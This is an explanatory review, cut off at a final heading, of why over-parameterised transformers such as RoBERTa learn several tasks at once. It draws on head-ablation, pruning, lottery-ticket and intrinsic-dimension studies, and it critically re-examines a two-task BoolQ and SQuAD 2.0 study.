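# Why over-parameterised language models can learn many tasks at once: explanations from structural analysis

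## The question, and the two-task study that posed it

Multi-task learning means training a single model on several tasks at once. In language processing, it usually starts from a pretrained transformer, a neural network that has already learned the general regularities of text from a very large corpus. The alternative is to train a separate copy of the pretrained network for each task. The shared model often does about as well as the separate copies, which is surprising because it has only as many adjustable weights as one copy and must use them for all the tasks.

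Micheli, Heinrich and colleagues (2021) saw this effect with only two tasks in *Structural analysis of an all-purpose question answering model*. They trained one network to answer two kinds of question and compared it with two networks of the same size, each trained on one kind. Then they switched off pieces of the joint network, one at a time, to understand "why over-parameterized language models are strong multitask learners". UnifiedQA, a 2020 system with 11 billion parameters that they cite, had already matched single-task models on the same two datasets. Their own networks had 125 and 355 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards but makes it practical to remove every attention head in turn and look at all the results.

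### Inside the network

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two networks in the study, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each part of a layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, rather than overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and later parts receive the output of earlier ones only through it.

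Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head turns the residual stream at each position into three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

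softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key, which is 64 in RoBERTa-base. The model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. Heads in the same layer compute independently of one another, so researchers can disable one and leave the others running.

The rest of a layer is the MLP block, a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. In this design, the MLP blocks hold about twice as many weights as the attention heads. Here, "component" means either an attention head or a whole MLP block.

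Training happens in two stages. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, pretrained the network on more than 160 gigabytes of English text. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict them, which needs no human labels. Fine-tuning then adds a small new output layer and continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task. A multi-task model loses nothing if it performs as well on each task as the single-task baseline, a model of the same size fine-tuned on that task alone.

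### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

In statistics, a model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than the data can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well. RoBERTa-base is clearly over-parameterised during fine-tuning. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports 9,427 training examples for BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions in the study, which gives the model about 13,000 parameters per example. During pretraining, by contrast, there are over a thousand characters of text for every parameter.

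The other meaning is relative to a task rather than a dataset. The network has more parameters than the task needs, so removing many of them has little effect on its performance. This is the meaning that matters for multi-task learning, because the spare parameters would leave room for a second task. Neither meaning implies the other. A network may have far more weights than training examples and still rely on all of them once trained. Only an experiment on the trained network can show whether it does.

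*AdapterFusion* (2020) reports experiments that froze all the pretrained weights of RoBERTa-base and trained only small inserted modules, which added less than 1% to the size of the network. The model scored 80.8% on BoolQ this way, compared with 81.9% with full fine-tuning. So learning the task takes very few new weights. But the model still uses the frozen weights for every answer, and the result doesn't show how many of them the task could do without.

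### Two kinds of question in one model

In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) gathered yes/no questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph. One question is whether France has both a Prime Minister and a President. The paragraph describes how responsibilities divide between the two offices, so a reader has to infer that both exist. By their count, fewer than 40% of the questions can be answered by spotting a paraphrase. A model that always answers "yes" scores 62.17% on the development set (labelled questions held back for testing), and human annotators reach about 90%.

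The other task is extractive, so the model must mark where the answer starts and ends in a paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) extended an existing dataset of this kind to create SQuAD 2.0, adding 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph but that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The Act looks like a plausible answer, but the model should abstain. The usual score on SQuAD 2.0 is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the predicted answer and the true one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets full marks and any other response gets zero.

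Micheli and his co-authors shuffled the two training sets together, and nothing in the input marks each question's type. An output layer takes the vector at the first position and assigns one of four labels: no, yes, extractive with an answer, or extractive without one. Two more output layers score each token of the paragraph as a possible start or end of the answer. In training, the label error has full weight, while the start and end errors each have half weight and count only when there is an answer to extract. Given a paragraph about Super Bowl 50, the same model answers "yes" when asked whether the Denver Broncos won, extracts the date when asked when the game took place, and labels a question about the Broncos' coach as unanswerable.

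The joint model therefore has to sort the questions as well as answer them. To see how hard the sorting is, the researchers trained a network with 2 layers and 2 heads per layer to do only that. It did this well, so the sorting should take up very little of the larger network.

Here are the scores on the two development sets. A dash marks a score that does not apply or that the researchers did not report.

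| Fine-tuned on | Base model, BoolQ accuracy | Base model, SQuAD 2.0 F1 | Large model, BoolQ accuracy | Large model, SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ only | 79.1 | – | 85.3 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 only | – | 81.0 | – | 89.2 |
| Both, mixed | 76.0 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 88.8 |
| BoolQ, then SQuAD 2.0 | – | 81.8 | – | – |
| SQuAD 2.0, then BoolQ | 81.0 | – | – | – |

Micheli and colleagues conclude that the joint model suffers no significant drop, which fairly describes three of the four comparisons. On the fourth, BoolQ with the base model, joint training lowered the score by 3.1 points, or about a hundred questions out of 3,270. With the large model, the drop was 0.8 points. So "without loss" is an approximation, and how good it is depends on how far one can trust differences of this size.

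### How much of the difference is noise

A development set is a sample of questions, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). For BoolQ's development set of 3,270 questions, this is 0.71 points at an accuracy of 79.1% and 0.75 points at 76%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.03 points. The base model's loss of 3.1 points is three standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 5.1. For the large model, the interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.9, so the result is compatible with no loss and with a loss of two points.

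This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because two models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also supports pairing, reporting that in controlled experiments, pairing combined with averaging over repeated predictions reveals differences several times smaller. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so the paired variance per question is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the gap in accuracy. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on BoolQ five times and found that two runs agree on 94.78% of the answers. If the single-task and joint models disagreed no more than that, the standard error would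 fall to 0.40 points, and a loss of 0.8 would be borderline significant. They probably disagree more, because they were trained differently, and at 10% disagreement the standard error would be 0.55 points.

The random seed also affects results, because it fixes the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) showed with 2,100 runs of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, that changing only the seed can change results a great deal. The standard deviation across runs was about 7 points on an entailment task with 2,500 training examples, but 0.3 on a sentiment task with 67,000.

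BoolQ lies between those two in size, and the published figures for its spread differ widely. Zhou and colleagues report a mean of 85.05% for RoBERTa-large with a standard deviation of 0.24. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) gives 80% for the base model and 85% for the large one, with confidence intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 points either side. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, report 83.20% with a standard deviation of 7.39 over ten seeds of RoBERTa-large. They also describe runs that collapse and give the same answer to every question. One such collapse would explain their figures, since nine runs at 85.5% and one at the always-yes score of 62.17% produce that mean and standard deviation. So the large model seems to be very steady on BoolQ except when a run collapses, and neither of the large models in the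 two-task study did. If the ordinary spread is a quarter of a point, even the loss of 0.8 is probably a real, if minor, effect of joint training.

The base model is harder to judge. *Where to start?* (2022) reports a mean of 77.09% for RoBERTa on BoolQ with a standard deviation of 3.19 over five seeds, which is as large as the loss in question. Single-task scores for the base model also vary between teams, from 79.1% in the two-task study to 80% in one of the papers above and 81.9% in the experiments with adapters. The joint model's 76% is almost six points below the last of these. Micheli and his co-authors trained each model once, and they say that results should be averaged over several runs.

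Besides chance, they suggest that the data mixture may explain why the joint model did worse on BoolQ. SQuAD 2.0 has 130,319 training questions, so extractive questions outnumbered yes/no questions by more than 13 to 1, and an average batch of 16 examples held about one yes/no question. The BoolQ model also trained with batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1e-5, while the joint model used the SQuAD model's batch size and learning rate. The joint model made five passes over the data where the SQuAD model made three, which could by itself explain its extra 0.4 points of F1. These differences don't overturn the main result, but they mean that the 3.1-point drop on BoolQ reflects one particular training setup, in which BoolQ was a small share of the data, and not how much the two tasks interfere with each other in general.

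### Why the authors set transfer aside

The obvious explanation for a joint model matching single-task models is transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on the other. Both tasks involve reading a Wikipedia paragraph with a question in mind, so what the model learns about that from one dataset should help with the other. If each task gained more from the other's data than it lost by sharing the weights, transfer would explain most of the joint model's performance.

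Micheli and colleagues give two reasons for thinking transfer is too weak for this. First, when they fine-tuned the base model on SQuAD 2.0 and then BoolQ, accuracy on BoolQ rose from 79.1% to 81%, a gain they call small. Second, they cite experiments in which Clark and colleagues trained a model on one of several other datasets before training it on BoolQ. Starting from SQuAD 2.0 gave 69.83%, against 69.60% with no earlier dataset, averaged over five runs. Starting from MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, gave 75.57%.

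The second reason is weaker than it looks. The model in those experiments was a recurrent network, not a pretrained transformer, and the researchers had recast SQuAD 2.0 as a choice between a correct answer and a distractor. Even in that setting, another question-answering dataset, Natural Questions, raised the score by 3.2 points when recast as choosing the paragraph that holds the answer. So a task from the extractive question-answering family transferred somewhat to yes/no questions.

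A later test in *What to Pre-Train on?* (Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) used the right network, RoBERTa-base. It trained adapters first on one of 42 other tasks and then on 1,000 BoolQ examples. With no other task first, the model scored 62.17%, so it had learned only to answer "yes". Training on SQuAD 2.0 first raised the score to 68.34%, and training on MultiNLI first raised it to 75.86%. Training first on the older SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions, left it at 62.17%. A plausible explanation is that SQuAD 2.0 gives the model practice in judging whether a paragraph supports a claim at all, which is close to what BoolQ requires.

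Transfer between the two tasks therefore exists, and with little data it can be worth six points. With all 9,427 BoolQ examples it has less to add, and the measured gain of 1.9 points is slightly under two standard errors of a difference between single runs. More importantly, training on the two datasets together did not produce the gain. Mixing them gave 76% on BoolQ, compared with 81% from training on one after the other, so something in joint training more than cancelled any help from SQuAD 2.0. The study's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. Transfer may contribute to the result but does not account for it, and an explanation has to consider how the network divides the work.

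### Switching off one head at a time

Ablation, which papers also call masking, pruning or knockout, means switching off part of a network and measuring what changes. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which Kadem and Zheng note lowers the risk of giving later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation. The change in score after ablating a head measures head importance, with a larger drop meaning that the task depended more on that head.

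Micheli and colleagues used zero ablation on each of the 144 heads of the joint base model. They set one head's attention weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream, ran the model on both development sets, and restored the head before moving on to the next.

Removing the head that mattered most for SQuAD 2.0 lowered F1 on that task by 5 points but raised accuracy on BoolQ by 2.5 points, more than any other removal did. That brought the joint model's BoolQ accuracy to 78.5%, close to the single-task baseline of 79.1%. Removing the head that mattered most for BoolQ lowered accuracy there by 4 points and raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.67 points, the second-largest gain on that task. Only one head was among the most important tenth for both tasks, and removing it lowered F1 by 1.8 points and accuracy by 1.2. How strongly the small overlap suggests specialisation depends on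 how much overlap one would expect by chance. The heads with the strongest effects were mostly in the middle layers.

Removing most of the other heads did not lower the score, and in many cases raised it slightly. Removing a head that has no real effect on a task still changes a few answers, and about half the time the score improves by chance. If each removal flipped 5% of the BoolQ answers at random, the standard error of the change in score would be about 0.4 points, and the largest change among 144 removals would typically be about one point. By this estimate, the drops of 4 and 5 points and the gain of 2.5 are real. The gain of 0.67 on SQuAD 2.0 is doubtful, especially because many of its questions share a paragraph and so are not independent. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading dataset whose questions share paragraphs.

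The authors then repeated the removals on the single-task models. The head that mattered most for SQuAD 2.0 in the joint model, and whose removal helped BoolQ, was also the most important head in the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 alone. In the model trained on BoolQ alone, it was the third most beneficial head. So from the same pretrained weights, training on either task alone makes this head useful for that task. In joint training, the head became useful for SQuAD 2.0, which had thirteen times as much data, and harmful for BoolQ.

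Micheli and colleagues interpret this as specialisation and suggest that pretraining leaves some heads better suited to learning than others, which they connect with the lottery ticket hypothesis about small trainable subnetworks. The result looks at least as much like two tasks competing for one useful head. If the network had as much spare capacity as the harmless removals seem to show, it is odd that the tasks would compete for that head while so many others contributed little. The 2.5-point gain from removing the head also suggests that this competition, and not only an unlucky seed, caused much of the base model's loss on BoolQ. However, one head in one run is limited evidence for this interpretation.

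The most ambitious claim in the paper is that the network contains two subnetworks of heads, each able to maintain single-task performance. The experiment does not establish this, because the authors removed heads one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and never tested a network with many heads missing. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot. Heads that are each dispensable on their own may therefore not be dispensable together. Later layers may also compensate for a missing head within the same pass, an effect known as self-repair. The authors acknowledge that their score ignores interactions between heads; testing every combination of 144 heads was infeasible. They also left the MLP blocks intact, although these contain most of the weights in each layer.

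### Five explanations

In the study, the joint model performed almost as well as single-task models. Most of its attention heads seemed idle when tested one at a time, a few mattered a great deal to one task, and one could have served both tasks. Five explanations of multi-task performance each start from a different part of these results.

The simplest explanation is that each task needs only part of the network, so a second task can use the spare capacity. A second is that training assigns different attention heads to different tasks, which reduces interference between them. A third is that the tasks mostly reuse the same mechanisms, many of which already exist after pretraining, so a new task needs little extra capacity but may compete with the others for the shared parts. A fourth is that a single head or MLP block can serve several tasks by storing their features along different directions.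 It can even store more features than it has dimensions, though overlapping directions cause some error. The fifth is that in a larger network, the weight changes needed for one task do less harm to performance on the others. This would fit the drop in the number of points lost on BoolQ, from 3.1 in the base model to 0.8 in the large one.

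## First view: each task needs only some of the heads

The simplest of the five explanations is that a pretrained network is much larger than any single task requires. Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models* that a shared model has to be large enough for all its tasks, so some of its parts are inevitably unnecessary for any given task. If the spare-capacity view is right, a model can learn a second task using parts that the first leaves idle, with little harm to performance on either.

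This view holds that one task leaves much of the network idle and that a second task uses the idle part. Nearly all the evidence concerns one task at a time.

### How many heads a trained network can lose

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off attention heads in two trained models without retraining them. One was BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, with 144 heads. The other was an English-to-French translation model with six layers. Each layer had 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation to the source.

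They first removed heads one at a time from the encoder, the half of the translation model that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of its 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, and removing four of those eight raised the score. They then kept only the best head in a single layer. This caused no significant drop in performance for any layer of BERT, or for most layers of the translation model. But in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source, it lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by more than 13 points.

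A second task would presumably need many heads, so the more relevant test is to remove many at once, from all over the network. There are too many combinations to try, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by a score that takes only one forward and backward pass over the data. They multiply the output of head h by a mask variable ξ_h, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measure how strongly the loss L reacts to a small change in it:

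I_h = E_x |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h| = E_x |Att_h(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x)|

Here Att_h(x) is the head's output on example x, and E_x is the average over examples. The second form follows from the first by the chain rule. The derivative gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if the mask went from 1 to 0. Taking the absolute value stops examples on which the head helps from cancelling examples on which it hurts. It also means a harmful head can score as high as a helpful one, so pruning by this score tends to keep both.

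Michel and colleagues removed heads 10% at a time, lowest-scoring first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance fell noticeably, after which it fell sharply. BERT could lose more on some other tasks: 50% on judging grammaticality and recognising paraphrases, and 60% on sentiment. So although most heads can be removed individually, far fewer can be removed together.

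In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues let training choose the heads instead. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training a finished translation model with a penalty on open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σ_h P(gate h is not zero)

Ideally the penalty would count the open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. So during training they drew each gate at random from a distribution that gives some probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1, and penalised the probability that the gate was open. A larger λ closes more gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

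The encoder had 48 heads. On English–Russian data from WMT, an annual translation competition, ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, keeping just four heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. The last heads to be pruned mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

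These shares are much larger than those of Michel and colleagues, probably largely because the extra training let the surviving heads take over work from the ones removed. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Michel and colleagues' figures of 20% and 40% estimate how much of a finished network is idle as it stands, while the share that Voita and colleagues removed comes closer to estimating how few heads the task needs.

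Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied the gradient score to a far larger model, OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. The model did 14 tasks, including BoolQ, from prompts alone, without fine-tuning. This is closer to what the view has to explain, because the same weights served every task. Average accuracy changed little when they removed up to about 70% of the heads, starting with the least important for each task. They could remove only about 20% of the MLP blocks before average accuracy fell, or 10% when the prompt contained worked examples.

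| Study | Model and task | Removed | Further training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Translation, English–French | 20% of heads | No | None noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT-base, MultiNLI | 40% of heads | No | None noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues | Translation, English–Russian, WMT | 79% of encoder heads | Yes | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues | Translation, English–Russian, subtitles | 92% of encoder heads | Yes | 0.25 BLEU |
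| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B, 14 tasks | 70% of heads | No | Little change on average |
| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B, 14 tasks | 20% of MLP blocks | No | Little change on average |

The number of heads a task needs also depends on which other parts of the model have been removed. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT for as long as it kept 90% of its full score on a task. 22% of the heads remained when they pruned only heads, and 49% remained when they also pruned MLP blocks. Some heads may therefore be unnecessary in the full network only because the MLP blocks can do the same work.

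### Recent models

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. Bansal and colleagues suggest that OPT-66B may be undertrained. If so, models with more training should have fewer idle heads.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to this. It reports experiments that removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. A few layers were dispensable, such as early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Removing certain others caused sharp drops in school mathematics and code generation, while summarisation stayed largely stable. By contrast, the paper describes classification as relatively robust to the loss of layers. A layer contains an MLP block as well as all its heads, so the result doesn't show that individual heads are necessary. But it suggests that the early studies got high figures partly because they tested the kinds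 of task that survive pruning best.

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) examines individual heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The method masks each head in turn, measures how much the loss on a task rises, and uses this to decide which weights to delete. With 10–20% of the weights removed, it usually did better than Wanda, a common pruning method, and its relative advantage reached 61% on a set of science questions. A gap that wide means that deleting the wrong weights already hurts performance badly at light levels of pruning.

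The 2019 percentages are also hard to apply directly to some newer models, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) therefore removes those heads as a group. Overall, the pattern seems to hold for classification and summarisation, but much less reliably for tasks that take many steps of reasoning.

### Similar heads, idle heads and small updates

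Researchers call a part redundant if they can remove it without a measurable drop in performance, but they also use the word without removing anything, for example when many heads resemble each other. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the attention of BERT's heads and found clear clusters. The clusters were similar before and after fine-tuning, across tasks, and even on random sequences of tokens, so no particular task can have produced them. But two heads that attend to the same words may still copy different information from them, because each has its own value weights. Even exact duplicates may both be needed, because if a later layer depends on the sum of their outputs, removing one halves the signal.

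In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for similarity in the vectors that pass between layers, not in the heads. BERT-base produces 9,984 numbers per token, 768 at the input and 768 after each of its 12 layers. They grouped the numbers that rise and fall together, picked one at random from each group, and trained simple classifiers on only those. Dropping 85% of the numbers did not reduce accuracy on average. They could drop far more for individual tasks. For example, ten numbers from a fine-tuned BERT preserved at least 97% of the performance on recognising duplicate questions.

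The whole network still ran to compute the activations, and most of them were left out only from the final classifier's input, so this result does not mean that 85% of BERT can be removed. Some of the similarity also follows from the architecture, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

A third body of evidence concerns how little fine-tuning has to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write the fine-tuned weights as

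θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads z over the whole network. Training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the score that it gets from full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-large, this was 207 on a small paraphrase dataset and 774 on a much larger one. It fell as pretraining went on, and larger models tended to need fewer dimensions.

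There seems to be plenty of room for two tasks if each needs only a few hundred directions out of 355 million, but, as with the adapters, the intrinsic dimension measures what has to change in the model for a task, not what the model uses to perform it. The 90% threshold is also lenient, since it would allow the base model in the two-task study to lose almost eight points on BoolQ, when the dispute is over a loss of three. Aghajanyan and colleagues also fitted each task separately. Storing a short list of numbers for each task and loading the right one takes little storage, but it doesn't show that one set of weights can do both tasks.

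So only the removal experiments are direct evidence that a task leaves part of the network idle, and self-repair complicates even those.

### Why a network that can shrink may have to start large

Even if ten encoder heads are enough for translation, training all 48 and then pruning can give a slightly better model than starting with fewer. Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention, then trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. With 75 of 144 heads, the pruned model scored 29.62 BLEU on WMT and the one that started small scored 29.47, against 29.6 for the full model. With 26 heads, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the small one 28.41. Some of this advantage, which was at most half a point, may come from the extra training that the pruned models received.

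The best-known explanation comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, in which Frankle and Carbin (2018) propose that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that could match it if trained alone from the same starting weights for no longer than the full network. To find one, they train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and train again. In small image-recognition networks, they found such "winning tickets" with 10–20% of the weights or fewer. The tickets did much worse when given new random starting weights, so the starting values matter as well as the choice of connections, and no one knows in advance which choice will work. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks, but they did not test this.

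Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, repeated the procedure starting from BERT's pretrained weights. They found subnetworks that matched the full model with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, depending on the task. On MultiNLI, a subnetwork with 30% of the weights scored 82.6%, compared with 82.4% for the full model. A randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size scored 67.5%, and the original subnetwork scored 61.0% when its pretrained weights were replaced with random ones.

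Michel and colleagues also found that some heads become dispensable during training. They trained a smaller German–English model and pruned a copy after each pass over the data. In the copies from the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score. A network may therefore need its full size to find a good solution, and only afterwards have parts to spare. Whether a second task can use those parts depends on whether they can still learn.

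### What the idle parts can learn

Prasanna and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this. For each of nine language tasks, they built a "good" subnetwork of BERT from the heads and MLP blocks that survived pruning. They also built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the pruned parts plus a random sample of the survivors. They then reset both subnetworks to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned each one.

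The bad subnetworks learned surprisingly well, averaging 0.67 over the nine tasks. That is about the same as a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors, and well above the 0.52 of a similarly pruned BERT with random weights. Subnetworks chosen at random mostly did as well as the good ones. The parts that survived pruning also varied a great deal between random seeds, because most heads and MLP blocks had similarly low importance scores. These results support the spare-capacity view, which requires that the idle parts be able to learn something else.

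But they did not learn every task well. The bad subnetwork reached 80% on MultiNLI, only a few points below the full model. On RTE, a similar task with about 2,500 training examples, it reached 58%. Always giving the more common answer scores 53%, and Liang and colleagues got 69.2% from the full BERT-base. A second task limited to the leftovers could therefore lose far more performance than either task lost in the two-task study. This suggests that joint training does not limit the second task to the leftovers.

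Studies that compare tasks support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that a subnetwork selected for one task usually did not work for another, as one would expect if tasks need different parts. But a subnetwork selected on the pretraining task, with 30% of the weights, worked for all the tasks when they fine-tuned it on each separately. So tasks may not need different parts, even if they end up with them.

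In OPT-66B, the tasks relied on many of the same heads. Bansal and colleagues compared the most important 30% of heads for ReCoRD, a reading task, with the same share for two commonsense tasks, and found overlaps of 71% and 76%. Random sets of that size would overlap by 30%. The researchers also ranked heads and MLP blocks by average importance over all 14 tasks, then removed the lowest-ranked 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP blocks. Average accuracy with no examples in the prompt fell by only 5 points. Most of the tasks therefore used the same minority of heads, and the rest went unused for nearly everything tested. Those other heads may well do something that the 14 tasks don't measure.

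### Sharing tickets across tasks

Liang and colleagues tried to use spare capacity deliberately. They first showed that light pruning can improve BERT on a single task. They removed the heads and MLP blocks with the lowest gradient scores, reset the rest to their pretrained weights, and fine-tuned again. At the best level of pruning, called the "super ticket", the average score over eight tasks rose by 0.9 points for BERT-base and 1.0 for BERT-large. The gain was 3.3 points on RTE, which has a small training set, but only about 0.4 on a task with 364,000 examples. Their explanation is that surplus parts can harm performance by making a model more sensitive to chance patterns in a small training set.

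For multi-task training, they found a super ticket for each task and let each task update only the heads in its own ticket. Several tasks could therefore train the same head, and heads in no ticket were removed. Compared with ordinary multi-task training, this raised the average score from 82.4 to 83.3 with BERT-base and from 84.4 to 85.4 with BERT-large. Results varied by task. With BERT-base, accuracy on one paraphrase task rose from 80.6% to 87.0%, while the score for grammaticality fell from 54.0 to 52.0.

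With BERT-large, the shared model kept 83.3% of its weights, only slightly more than the single-task average of 81.7%. If pruning had removed different parts for each task, almost every part would have been in some task's ticket, and the shared model would have kept nearly everything. Largely the same parts seem to be unnecessary for the eight tasks, much as with the 14 tasks in OPT-66B.

### What the view predicts, and its gap

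If spare capacity explains multi-task performance, we should be able to remove many heads at once from a jointly trained model without harming a given task. The more tasks the model learns, the fewer heads we should be able to remove without harming any of them. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which H heads learn F hidden features, and finds that about H − F heads can be removed. By the same reasoning, two tasks with F₁ and F₂ features, S of them shared, would leave about H − (F₁ + F₂ − S) heads spare. The tasks should start to harm each other only when that number reaches zero.

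On this view, pruning a network before training should hurt a joint model sooner than a single-task one. In the two-task study, the larger network had a smaller loss on BoolQ, which fits this prediction but fits the fifth explanation equally well. A stronger test would start from the same pretrained network each time, remove progressively more heads, and compare joint and single-task training at each step.

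Even if these predictions held, the view would not explain how a second task comes to use the heads that the first leaves idle. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and it has no rule that reserves a head for the task already using it. Both tasks may well end up using a head that is useful after pretraining, because adjusting it quickly reduces the loss on each.

Ticket sharing gets round this by assigning parts to tasks explicitly. *MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that combine several types of input, citing the pruning results as a reason to give each type its own heads instead of discarding the surplus. On four tasks of understanding Japanese conversation, the *MOSAIC* model beat a conventional one by 7.4 points with 72% fewer parameters in its main network. But the *MOSAIC* model also separates the MLP blocks and controls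 which losses train which weights, so the gain can't be credited to the heads alone. Ordinary joint training makes no such assignments, and in the two-task study both tasks appeared to compete for one head.

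## Second view: different heads take on different tasks

On the specialisation view, training itself makes each task depend mostly on its own group of heads, so an update for one task leaves the other tasks' heads largely unchanged.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a network might divide this way. When it has to handle several kinds of information at once, it must keep them separable. If the same neurons serve two kinds of computation, an update that improves one will also tend to disturb the other.

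The study's evidence comes from neurons in the MLP blocks, not from heads. It covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers found the most important 0.1% of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from a version of the problem that has a different answer. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9 points on average, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. This is the best recent evidence that different parts of a trained network specialise, but they specialise by domain, and tasks within a domain share many of their neurons. Two reading tasks such as BoolQ and SQuAD 2.0 would probably fall in the same domain, so this specialisation would not separate them.

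### How training could divide the heads

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, proved that heads divide the work in a very small model with a single layer of attention. Each prompt contains example inputs and outputs from several unrelated linear regression problems, and the model has to predict the outputs for a new input. At first the loss falls slowly, while each head starts to specialise in one problem. The loss then drops suddenly as each head specialises fully and stops interfering with the other problems. By the end, one head produces nearly all of the output for each problem. The starting weights determine which head handles which problem.

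The proof assumes that there are enough heads for all the tasks and that the tasks have nothing in common. But language tasks have a lot in common, and some heads in a pretrained network are already much more useful than others. Even for regression problems, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a similar model in which some combinations of the number of heads and the number of tasks lead to superposition rather than one head per task. So gradient descent can divide tasks among heads without any rule that reserves heads for tasks, but it doesn't always do so.

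### Removing one task's heads and testing the others

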